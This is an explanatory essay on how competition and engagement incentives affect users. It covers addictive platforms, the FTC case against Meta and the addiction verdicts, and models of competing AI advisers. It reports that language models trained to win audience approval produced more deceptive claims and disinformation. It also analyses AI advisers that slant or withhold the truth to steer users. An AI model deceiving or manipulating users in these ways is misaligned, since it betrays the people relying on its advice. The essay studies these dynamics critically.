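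Users may still prefer the addictive free version. In the first example, two services with *d* = 0 are worth 1.264 to the user and one alone is worth 0.865, so each platform can charge the difference, about 0.40. After paying both, she has 0.465 left, compared with 0.775 when the services were free and addictive. Ichihashi and Kim prove that the user is always better off with the free, addictive services if there are two or more platforms and her total time is fixed and costs her nothing. When services are addictive, time saved on one is unusually tempting to spend on another. They are good substitutes in that respect, so each platform has to offer her more to keep her.

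The fees move about 0.80 from the user to the companies, which somebody could in principle tax or return, whereas addictiveness destroys about 0.49 of the value of the services. A monopolist that charged a price would build an equally good service and take the whole 0.865.

Many companies now combine advertising with a fee, but this may not remove the problem. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) argues that these hybrid platforms also invest too little in quality. A platform can't see how much each user values its content, so it has to leave users some of the gains to get them to choose the plan it intends for them. When the platform relies on advertising, better content increases the amount it has to leave them. Users who wouldn't pay much for content still benefit, because a platform with many profitable ads offers them more of it.

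### Training language models to win an audience

Ichihashi and Kim's platforms choose their tricks deliberately. A company that trains a language model to please an audience could end up with harmful tricks that nobody chose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training models to sell products, win votes and attract likes. (The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competitions that push everyone to sacrifice something they value.)

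The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models had to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, the researchers gave the models 1,024 real texts and told them to stay faithful to the source.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The characters read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, commented on them and chose one. One method trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

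El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new texts, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. In their summary, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

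Only the engagement figures come from one model trained in one way. The sales figures combine Llama's results under the two training methods, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm. In the table, each gain and its matching harm come from the same model, trained with text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of choices against itself.

| Task and model | Choices won against the original | Harm measured | Messages with that harm, before and after |
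|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive claims | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive claims | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, though from low levels. The 188.6% increase took disinformation from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so disinformation doesn't have to rise with popularity.

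"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers that were not in the source text. This check would catch a trained model's post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from "at least 78" to 80, but it would miss a false accusation without a number. It would also count a correct figure as disinformation if the trained model remembered it from elsewhere. The check for deceptive marketing was broader, and its examples include a pitch that invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a watch case.

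There seems to be no independent replication yet. The closest is El and Zou's own second run, which described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more choices. Averaged over both models and both training methods, deceptive marketing rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. The evidence is therefore stronger for exaggeration and populism than for invented facts.

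El and Zou tested real people on only one task, sales pitches, and they also preferred the trained model's writing. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches and chose the trained Llama's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its result with the simulated audience. The participants only read the pitches and didn't buy the products, so they couldn't find out from using the case that it wasn't silicone and then leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims, which could reduce the harm.

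The experiment is better evidence about training on approval than about competition. During training, each model competed only against its own other attempts, and no rival adapted to it. El and Zou didn't vary the number of competitors or include a monopolist for comparison. A monopolist that trained its model on likes could get the same result, much as OpenAI got a flattering GPT-4o partly by training on thumbs-up clicks. Competition matters if it makes companies train this way when they otherwise wouldn't. That is plausible, since a seller who gives up six percentage points of sales may go out of business, but the experiment didn't test it.

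Companies that supply models can prevent some of the training that competition encourages. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

El and Zou also expect AI assistants to do more of people's shopping, with sellers' models writing for other models. A simulated audience would then closely resemble the real one, and a seller could test thousands of pitches on a copy of the buyer's assistant before sending any. Users' safety in such a market would depend on how well their assistants check claims against other sources. The characters GPT-4o-mini played had no way to do this.

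### When an addictive rival makes a platform more generous

A rival's addictive design can also push a platform to treat its users better. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model an app whose users come and go. Each time a user opens it, the app chooses between content that earns more now, such as extra advertisements, and content the user enjoys more. Enjoyable content increases the user's interest, which makes later visits more likely. While the user is away, the app can't earn money or win back interest.

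The example uses Instagram, with invented numbers. A user with moderate interest opens the app on 60% of days, and a user with high interest on 90%. Instagram earns 1 unit of income from an ordinary visit. To move a user from moderate to high interest, Instagram has to give up 6 units on one visit, for instance by removing the ads and paying for better content. It values income a day later at 95% of the same income today.

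At first, a day away has no effect on whether the user returns. Instagram's expected earnings are worth 12.4 if it leaves interest at the moderate level and 12.1 if it pays the cost of raising it, so it leaves interest at the moderate level.

Then Instagram's competitors become more addictive. A user who skips a day on Instagram may get absorbed in another app, so the chance of returning the next day falls by half, to 30% for a moderately interested user and 45% for a highly interested one. Instagram now expects to earn 9.4 if it does nothing and 10.7 if it pays to raise interest, so it pays, and the user opens the app on about 82% of days instead of 60%. Instagram earns less than before, but it spends more to keep the user because each skipped day now loses it more money.

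This may or may not be good for the user. Calvano and colleagues describe the result as fewer advertisements and a better experience, but in the same example they call the high-interest state "addicted" and the moderate one "healthy usage". The improvement is also brief. Instagram gives up revenue on the first visit and then goes back to earning the usual amount, so the user has one very good day and then returns more often to an app that is no better than before.

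The effect also tends to be limited to apps that users are already likely to return to, since an app people rarely open may not be able to raise their interest enough to justify the expense. The example assumes that competitors stay as they are, whereas real ones would respond to Instagram's move. Calvano and colleagues leave open what happens when several apps keep adjusting to one another, as Meta, TikTok and YouTube do.

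## What antitrust cases and media markets show about competition

The best record of how Meta, TikTok and YouTube adjust to one another comes from a US antitrust lawsuit against Meta. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of illegally maintaining a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of testimony and ruled for Meta in November 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) draws on internal experiments that companies rarely publish.

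The outcome depended on which apps counted as Meta's rivals. The FTC argued that, as places to keep up with friends, Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. If both count, Meta has about 30% of the time people spend on these apps. If TikTok counts but YouTube doesn't, Meta has 54%, as estimated by the FTC's expert. Courts typically require a share of at least 60% before they find monopoly power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025).

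### How rivalry changed the feeds

Americans now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks for each user. In the two years to January 2025, the share of Facebook time spent on friends' posts fell by almost a quarter, while the share spent on Reels, Meta's short videos, more than doubled. On Instagram, the friends' share fell by more than a third and the Reels share more than tripled.

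Boasberg traced this to several causes. Phones and mobile data got better, and so did the algorithms that pick videos. Friend lists filled up with old acquaintances, and people began to share in private messages instead of posting publicly. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and as it caught on, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta responded by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

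Competition forced Meta to change its product, and copying TikTok was expensive. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of Meta's apps, TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. A monopolist with secure customers would have had little reason to accept these costs.

Competition also made the products more alike. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were practically indistinguishable, and that this was deliberate. TikTok also added ways to find and message friends, and the head of Instagram testified that the two apps had "met in the middle". Having several owners did not make the main feeds very different, so someone who dislikes a feed of strangers' videos will find much the same thing on competing apps. People who want to hear from friends can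 still do so in group chats.

### Where people went when an app disappeared

To decide whether the apps were rivals, the court looked at what people did when one of them became unavailable.

| Event | What happened to other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and time on Instagram 150% |
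| Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021 | TikTok gained the most use, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose 58% or 72%, and on Facebook 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |

To check whether usage in India would have grown without the ban, the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, compared India with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier usage matched India's. In that mix, time on Facebook didn't change over the nine months, and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%.

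List also ran an experiment, which Boasberg considered the best single piece of evidence. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. A control group received a fixed payment. The people paid to cut back reduced their use by about two-thirds and spent more of the freed time on YouTube than on any other app.

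People already spend a lot of time on YouTube, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of phone time. An app that normally took 10% of someone's time and got 27% of the freed time would score 2.7. Among people paid to avoid Instagram, TikTok scored 2.7, YouTube 2.5, Facebook 2.4 and Snapchat 2.1. Hardly anything else scored much above 1.

This evidence has limits, some of which Boasberg acknowledged. Outages are short, and India is a different market. A ban also removes an app completely, whereas the legal question was whether users would leave if Meta made its apps slightly worse. Meta's experts produced much of the analysis, although the FTC offered no competing measurements of substitution.

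The results show that these apps take some of their users' time from one another, which is the business stealing in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms. In that model, whether rivalry harms users depends on how many of the freed hours go to sleep, work or friends instead of another app, and a score of 2.7 doesn't measure that.

### How the court judged quality

Facebook and Instagram have always been free, so the FTC couldn't point to a rise in price. It argued instead that they had become worse, which for a free product is equivalent to a price increase. As evidence, it cited more advertisements, falling scores in user surveys, and fewer posts from friends.

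Boasberg rejected all three, largely because of how users behaved. When Facebook removed ads for a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time there. In Europe, where Meta sells ad-free versions from €5.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users have bought one. Boasberg concluded that people barely mind the ads, and found that the ads had become more relevant.

The surveys included questions about whether Facebook cared about its users and was good for the world. Meta's head of survey research testified that they mainly measured the company's reputation. Scores rose after Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely between countries where the apps were identical. This is a fair objection to these questions, but it applies less to surveys about specific posts people have just seen, such as those in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

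Users also told Meta that they wanted more posts from friends, but Boasberg wrote that "their actions tell a different story". Facebook had increased friends' posts by 20% for some users and reduced them by 20% for others, and neither group's time on the app changed noticeably. Instagram had withheld Reels from a control group, and users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it.

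The experiment with friends' posts is weak evidence that people didn't care about seeing them. If people spend the same amount of time on a feed whether it has more or fewer friends' posts, time may be a poor measure of what those posts are worth. A short message from a sister can matter more than ten minutes of cooking videos. Boasberg's better argument relied on Meta's internal finding that friends were posting less, which left the company with fewer of their posts to show.

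The Reels experiment is harder to interpret. By itself, the extra time people spent could reflect the pull on an impulsive self that Kleinberg and colleagues model. But too strong a pull would drive people away, and Reels made them slightly more likely to stay, which suggests that many users got something they valued. Or people without Reels may have gone to TikTok for the same videos, in which case the experiment mostly measured how much an app loses by being the only one without them.

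Even if behaviour is a poor guide to wellbeing, Boasberg's main conclusion stands, because a company that would lose users' time by making its app worse has rivals, whether or not that time benefits them. But in that case, his finding that Meta's apps have "continuously improved" doesn't show that they have become better for people. A court that measures quality by time spent would count a more addictive design as an improvement. It might then conclude that a market is working well because competition is intense, even when that competition is making everyone's feed worse.

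One witness testified that if Meta had kept its old apps unchanged, "we would just be crushed." That would be true whether rivals had found better ways to serve people or to hook them.

### The appeal

The FTC announced on January 20, 2026 that it would appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). It argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued in 2020, rather than at trial. Boasberg had read the law as allowing an order only against a current or imminent violation, so he never decided whether buying Instagram had harmed competition. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FTC could have sued under another law, which bans anticompetitive acquisitions and doesn't require proof of a monopoly.

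A group of economists makes a deeper objection in the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), arguing that the court committed the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 Supreme Court case. The chemical company DuPont sold most of America's cellophane, but the Supreme Court decided that it had no monopoly because customers could switch to other wrappings, even though cellophane cost two to seven times as much. Any monopolist raises its price until a further rise would drive too many customers away, so customers' readiness to switch at that price doesn't prove that the price is competitive.

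By this argument, Meta's apps may already have been worse than they would have been if Instagram had stayed independent. People's willingness to switch to TikTok would then reveal little about what they had lost. The economists also read the 7% figure differently, as consistent with market power, because Meta has no reason to show fewer ads if removing all of them increases Facebook use so little.

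Boasberg had considered the fallacy and thought it a minor risk here. It can't explain why people turn to Facebook when TikTok disappears. People who downloaded TikTok also used Facebook 17% to 26% less, a much bigger effect than removing all the ads had. This is good evidence that Meta faces competition today, but it doesn't show what an independent Instagram would have become. It might have been a calmer rival or an earlier TikTok.

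The appeal was still pending in October 2026, when the FTC again urged the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The agency has a difficult task, because appeals courts usually overturn a trial judge's factual findings only if those findings are clearly wrong.

### Too little rivalry or too much

The FTC's case rests on the idea that a company has less reason to treat its customers well when they can't leave. Fiona Scott Morton, former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and David Dinielli applied this idea to Facebook in *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2020), arguing that its dominance meant more advertising and less privacy for users. Srinivasan's *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) argues that Facebook promised privacy when it had to win users from rivals such as MySpace,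 and backed away from that promise as those rivals declined.

Stucke (2022) takes nearly the opposite view in *Breaking Away*. He argues that when companies earn money by exploiting people's data and attention, more competition can make them try harder to do so. Breaking up such a company would leave each piece with the same business model and more rivals.

The two sides disagree about addiction less than they seem to. In *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (2022), Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein accept that heavy use of an addictive product can be a sign of harm, so regulators shouldn't treat more use as better. They still want to make it easier for new companies to enter the market, because having more companies makes it likelier that one will offer a safer service. Whether that helps depends on people choosing the safer service when they see it,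 and on the service being able to survive on the time they spend using it.

The Meta trial produced evidence for both sides. If Meta had been exploiting people who came for their friends, one would expect the parts of Facebook with the most friends' posts to carry the most ads. But Stories, which has the highest share of friends' posts among the main features, carries fewer ads than the main feed, and a new tab that shows only friends' posts has none. This counts against the FTC's version of the market-power argument, although Meta usually shows few ads in new features until people are used to them. But the rival that finally put pressure on Meta did so with a feed that held attention better, and nothing in the trial evidence suggests that Meta had to become gentler on users to compete.

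### What juries have decided

Juries have begun to decide whether the design of these apps harms people, a question the antitrust court didn't face. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

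Kaley said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. US law mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

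The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), YouTube had argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform. Months earlier, YouTube's resemblance to Instagram had helped Meta win its antitrust case in Washington. Both positions can be true, since different kinds of services may compete for the same free time.

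A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* previewed another trial in August 2026 over claims by several states. In October, a court began choosing jurors for a case against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

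These verdicts are weak evidence about whether competition caused the harm. Kaley originally sued four companies that compete for teenagers' time (TikTok and Snap settled before the trial). The companies could have built the features she blamed by copying one another, or each could have discovered separately that endless feeds keep people watching. A monopolist paid by advertisers might have built them too. The jurors had to decide whether the companies were careless and whether that hurt Kaley. They didn't have to decide whether she would have fared better in a market with more or fewer companies.

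The verdicts may matter more as a remedy. Plaintiffs can sue every company that uses a feature, so a company that drops autoplay for children has less reason to fear that its rivals will keep it. The sums are small so far, with $6 million equal to about 20 minutes of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. But thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

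### When radio stations and newspapers changed hands

Courts examine one market at a time, and nobody can observe what would have happened over the last decade if Instagram had stayed independent. Older media offer better comparisons because the number of owners or outlets changed more in some places than in others.

In 1952, the economist Peter Steiner explained why rival radio stations might all play the same thing. Suppose 70% of listeners want pop and 30% want jazz. If two rival stations both play pop, each gets 35% of listeners, so neither would switch to jazz and get only 30%. A single owner of both stations would play pop on one and jazz on the other to reach everybody. With three rivals, one would play jazz, because a third pop station would get only about 23% of listeners, while a jazz station would get 30%.

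A 1996 US law let one company own up to eight radio stations in the largest cities, up from four. To study how the resulting mergers affected variety, Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 local markets in 1993 and 1997 in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001). The law allowed more consolidation in big markets than in small ones, which helped them separate the effect of mergers from other changes in radio. Mergers reduced the entry of new stations but increased the number of formats, such as country or classic rock, relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose.

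Companies tended to give their stations similar but not identical formats, which Berry and Waldfogel interpret as a way of leaving no gap for a new competitor. Format labels also don't fully describe what stations play. In *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, Sweeting (2010) looked at the songs stations actually played and found that merged stations became less like each other but more like their remaining competitors, and that overall variety didn't increase.

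The radio studies therefore weaken the assumption that more owners always means more choice. They don't show that one owner would be best, because listeners in large cities could still choose among several companies after the mergers. The studies also measured variety rather than wellbeing, and a company can play ten kinds of music and choose them all to sell advertising.

Newspapers raise a different problem, because good reporting costs the same however many people read it. Cagé (2020), in *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*, followed local newspapers in France from 1944 to 2014. She compared counties where a new paper opened with similar counties where none did, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. After a new paper arrived, the papers split the same readers and each had less money for reporters, so the total number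 of journalists in the county fell substantially. Newspapers published fewer news articles, and fewer people voted in local elections.

The harm from a new newspaper was concentrated in counties where people were alike. Where readers differed more, papers could serve different groups, so a new one did little damage. By that reasoning, competition is most likely to lower quality when rivals offer the same product to the same audience, as short-video companies now do. But newspapers spend much of their money on newsrooms, while feeds get most of their videos free, so the comparison applies best to the expensive parts of curation, such as fact-checking and research on users' wellbeing.

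Historical evidence from the United States is more favorable to newspaper entry. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) used the opening and closing dates of daily papers between 1869 and 1928 and found that an additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of this effect came from a town's first paper, and a second or third added much less. At least for turnout, having some source of news mattered more than having competing sources.

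### A product its users would rather not have

Outages and payment experiments measure what an app is worth to one person while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered American college students real money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would pay, if others at their university deactivated too.

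On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. But they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The first two amounts would usually be taken to show that the apps are worth at least that much to their users, but many were on the apps because being the only one absent was worse than being there.

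Students at American universities aren't typical of all users, and four weeks without an app is different from a world in which it never existed. Some students may also have imagined that their friends would spend the freed time with them, but the Indian ban suggests that much of it would go to another app. Even so, the finding shows a problem with relying on the threat of users leaving to discipline companies. If leaving without one's friends costs a user $59, a platform can treat its users quite badly before they go, and a better rival has to persuade whole groups of friends to move at once.

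More competition doesn't remove this trap, and a monopoly could remove it only if its owner wanted people to use the app less. Such an owner could reduce everyone's use together, so that nobody missed out, but an owner paid by advertisers would have no reason to. A common rule, such as a school's ban on phones, could also reduce everyone's use together, without giving anyone control of the feed.

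### What AI companies promised

Companies that build AI assistants know this history, and some have promised not to repeat it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it wouldn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also said it tracked whether people came back each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and return visits are also a form of engagement.

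The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that in October, two months after the promise, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows rivalry pushing a company toward a measure that it had said it would only watch, though the goal didn't break the letter of the promise, since daily users aren't the same as time spent.

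OpenAI made a stronger promise about Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos that it launched in September 2025. It said the feed wouldn't optimize for time spent and would encourage people to make videos rather than just watch them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that if most users didn't feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better, OpenAI would change the app or, failing that, discontinue it. In March 2026, just before the first six months were up, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The closure came amid a wider effort to save computing power for other products, so it doesn't show that the pledge worked or that a feed run on such terms can't survive.

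In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on the free and cheapest paid plans, and repeated its promise not to optimize for time spent. Ads can earn more the longer people stay, so keeping that promise now costs OpenAI more than it did in 2025. Users cannot see which measures the company's engineers are trying to raise.

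## When competition between imperfect AI systems protects the user

Companies that don't share their users' interests may still serve them well if the companies want different things. For example, a doctor might consult AI systems from two rival drug makers, each of which wants to sell its own drug. She can't trust either system by itself, but each maker loses sales when the other's biased advice succeeds, and may do better by offering honest advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when this kind of competition benefits a user about as much as a perfectly aligned system would. The doctor example comes from the paper, but the numbers below are invented.

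### What one slanted adviser can do

Say drug A is right for 70% of patients and drug B for the other 30%, and the doctor can't tell which patients are which. Without advice, she gives everyone A and is right 70% of the time.

B's maker then offers her a system that can tell which drug each patient needs. If it recommended B for everyone, she would ignore it. So it recommends B for the 30% of patients who need it and for another 30% who don't, and A for the remaining 40%. Its recommendations of B are right half the time, which is just enough for her to follow them. The doctor now prescribes B to 60% of her patients and is still right only 70% of the time. She gains nothing from the system, even if she knows exactly how slanted it is.

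Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a case of what economists call Bayesian persuasion. A user has to guess a list of yes-or-no facts with help from a single AI system that knows the answers and whose aim is for her to guess "yes" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that a system pursuing this aim as well as it can closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. If the facts are statistically independent, it closes none of the gap.

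### The convex hull condition

In Collina and colleagues' model, several providers know things that would help the user choose an action. Each provider commits to a rule for how its system replies at any point in a conversation, which is roughly what a company does when it releases a finished AI model. The user knows how each system behaves in general, questions the systems and then acts. Each provider's payoff depends on the user's action and on the facts. The results describe Nash equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

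The convex hull condition requires that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to her of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) be the value to provider *i*. There must be weights w<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

−ε ≤ Σ w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

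Here ε is the largest mismatch between the mix and the user's interests. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the mix.

Suppose prescribing the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and to both makers, and each maker gets another 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug. Each maker then cares twice as much about a sale as about the patient. But the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so exactly one maker gets the extra 2, and the average of the two makers' payoffs is the value to the patient plus 1. The constant doesn't affect anyone's choices, so the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0.

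### Why somebody offers honest advice

| | Patients given the right drug | Payoff to A's maker | Payoff to B's maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 70% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| The doctor follows B's slanted system | 70% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| The doctor gets honest advice | 100% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The argument has four steps:

1. If the doctor does worse than she would with honest advice, the makers' total payoff is below 4.
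2. At least one maker is therefore getting less than it would if she had honest advice.
3. That maker can offer honest advice itself, and the doctor will use it because it is better for her.
4. The maker gains by switching, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

For example, if everyone gets A, B's maker can raise its payoff from 0.7 to 1.6 by being honest. If the doctor follows B's slanted system, A's maker can go from 1.5 to 2.4. The general proof uses the weighted mix in place of the total. When the mix only approximately matches the user's interests, she can lose up to 2ε.

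Merging the two makers would do no harm in this example, because the merged company would sell a drug either way and would care only about choosing the right one. This holds only if the two drugs are equally profitable. If a sale of B brought in 5 and a sale of A only 2, the merged company would push B on patients who needed A. Separate makers with the same unequal profits would still end up giving honest advice, because their biases cancel out in a mix of their interests that gives more weight to A's maker. Competition therefore works as long as some mix of the companies' interests is balanced, whereas a single company's own interests must be balanced.

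### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove the result for three kinds of user.

| How the user behaves | What else has to be true | The most she can lose compared with an aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| She consults every system and makes the best possible use of the answers | An aligned system could lead her to the best action, given everything that she and it know | 2ε |
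| She honestly reports her current estimates, and is likelier to choose an action the better it looks | Her information is worth less once she has the system's, and vice versa | 2ε, plus allowances for imperfect choices and for errors that shrink as the conversation gets longer |
| She tests every system and then uses only the best one | Nothing more | 2ε |

Under the extra assumption in the first row, honest advice leads to the same action no matter who gives it. The assumption holds if a system can tell the user everything it knows.

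The second row sounds the most realistic, but its guarantee is very weak in practice. By the theorem's formula, even a user with only two possible actions would need more than 10<sup>24</sup> rounds of conversation to be sure of losing at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may go much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The third row describes a situation like that of a hospital that tries several systems and signs a contract with one. This case needs the fewest assumptions about information, but the hospital's test has to reveal how each system will behave later. If a company updates its system after signing the contract, it has not really committed to how the system will behave.

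All three versions use a perfectly aligned system as the benchmark, so at best they show that many flawed providers can match a single ideal one. This is attractive because nobody has to build the ideal one. The guarantees cover the user's average payoff across situations, so a small average loss could include a rare disaster.

Variety among the providers isn't enough for the guarantee, which also depends on each provider responding to what the others offer. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. Their interests add up exactly to the judge's, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer passes off half of the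 guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then gets two-thirds of the verdicts right, no better than by convicting everyone.

### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AI systems can come closer to a person's views than any single system does.

| Data | Views to match | Systems in the mix | Error of the best mix, compared with the best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
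| ETHICS, 1,000 moral scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an everyday person | 100 rewordings of that instruction | About 52% lower |
| MovieLens, films with at least 20 ratings | Real viewers' average ratings | 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer | 71% to 75% lower, depending on the rule for the weights |
| OpinionQA, US opinion surveys | 50 randomly chosen people per survey | 9 language models | Consistently lower |

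The choice of weights mattered, as a simple average of all the systems did worse on MovieLens than the best single one. The best mixes gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 systems on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Results were similar when the systems played distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or an action-film fan.

These tests are fairly easy. On ETHICS, the target and all 100 systems were the same language model with different instructions. The reported errors are also averages, while the theorems require a close match for every action and every set of facts. Most importantly, rewording an instruction produces differences of opinion, whereas a drug maker's slant comes from its profits. The tests show that differing judgments can be combined into a better one, but they provide little evidence about whether companies' commercial interests cancel out.

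A second set of experiments simulated the competition itself, using three small tables of payoffs and up to six providers. In one table, the providers were fans of different film genres, with payoffs taken from real MovieLens ratings. The user had no information of her own, and each system sent her a single message. The providers took turns improving their offers until none could gain by changing. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user.

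The user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually higher. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second provider, so even a small market may help. However, in simulations for the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition didn't always help when the convex hull condition failed.

### When every provider wants the same wrong thing

The drug makers' slants cancel out because the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs. If some patients would do best with no drug, both makers still want the doctor to prescribe one, and no choice of weights removes that shared bias.

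The same problem arises if every provider values the user's good plus her time on the service:

U<sub>i</sub> = u + b<sub>i</sub> × time, where every b<sub>i</sub> is greater than zero

Any weighted average of these interests equals *u* plus time multiplied by a weighted average of the *b*'s. Since every *b* is positive, the weight on her time is always positive, and adding more providers of this kind can't reduce it to zero.

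When the condition fails, competition is no longer guaranteed to protect the user, but it still might. An example shows that she can be harmed. Suppose something online is worth staying up for on 60% of evenings, and AI assistants know which evenings those are. The user gets a payoff of 1 if she makes the right decision about staying up. Each provider also gets 1 when she decides correctly, plus 2 whenever she stays up.

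If no assistant tells her the truth, she stays up every evening and is right 60% of the time. Each provider then gets 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. If one assistant told her the truth, she would stay up on only 60% of evenings, and each provider would get 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. So no assistant tells her the truth, however many providers there are.

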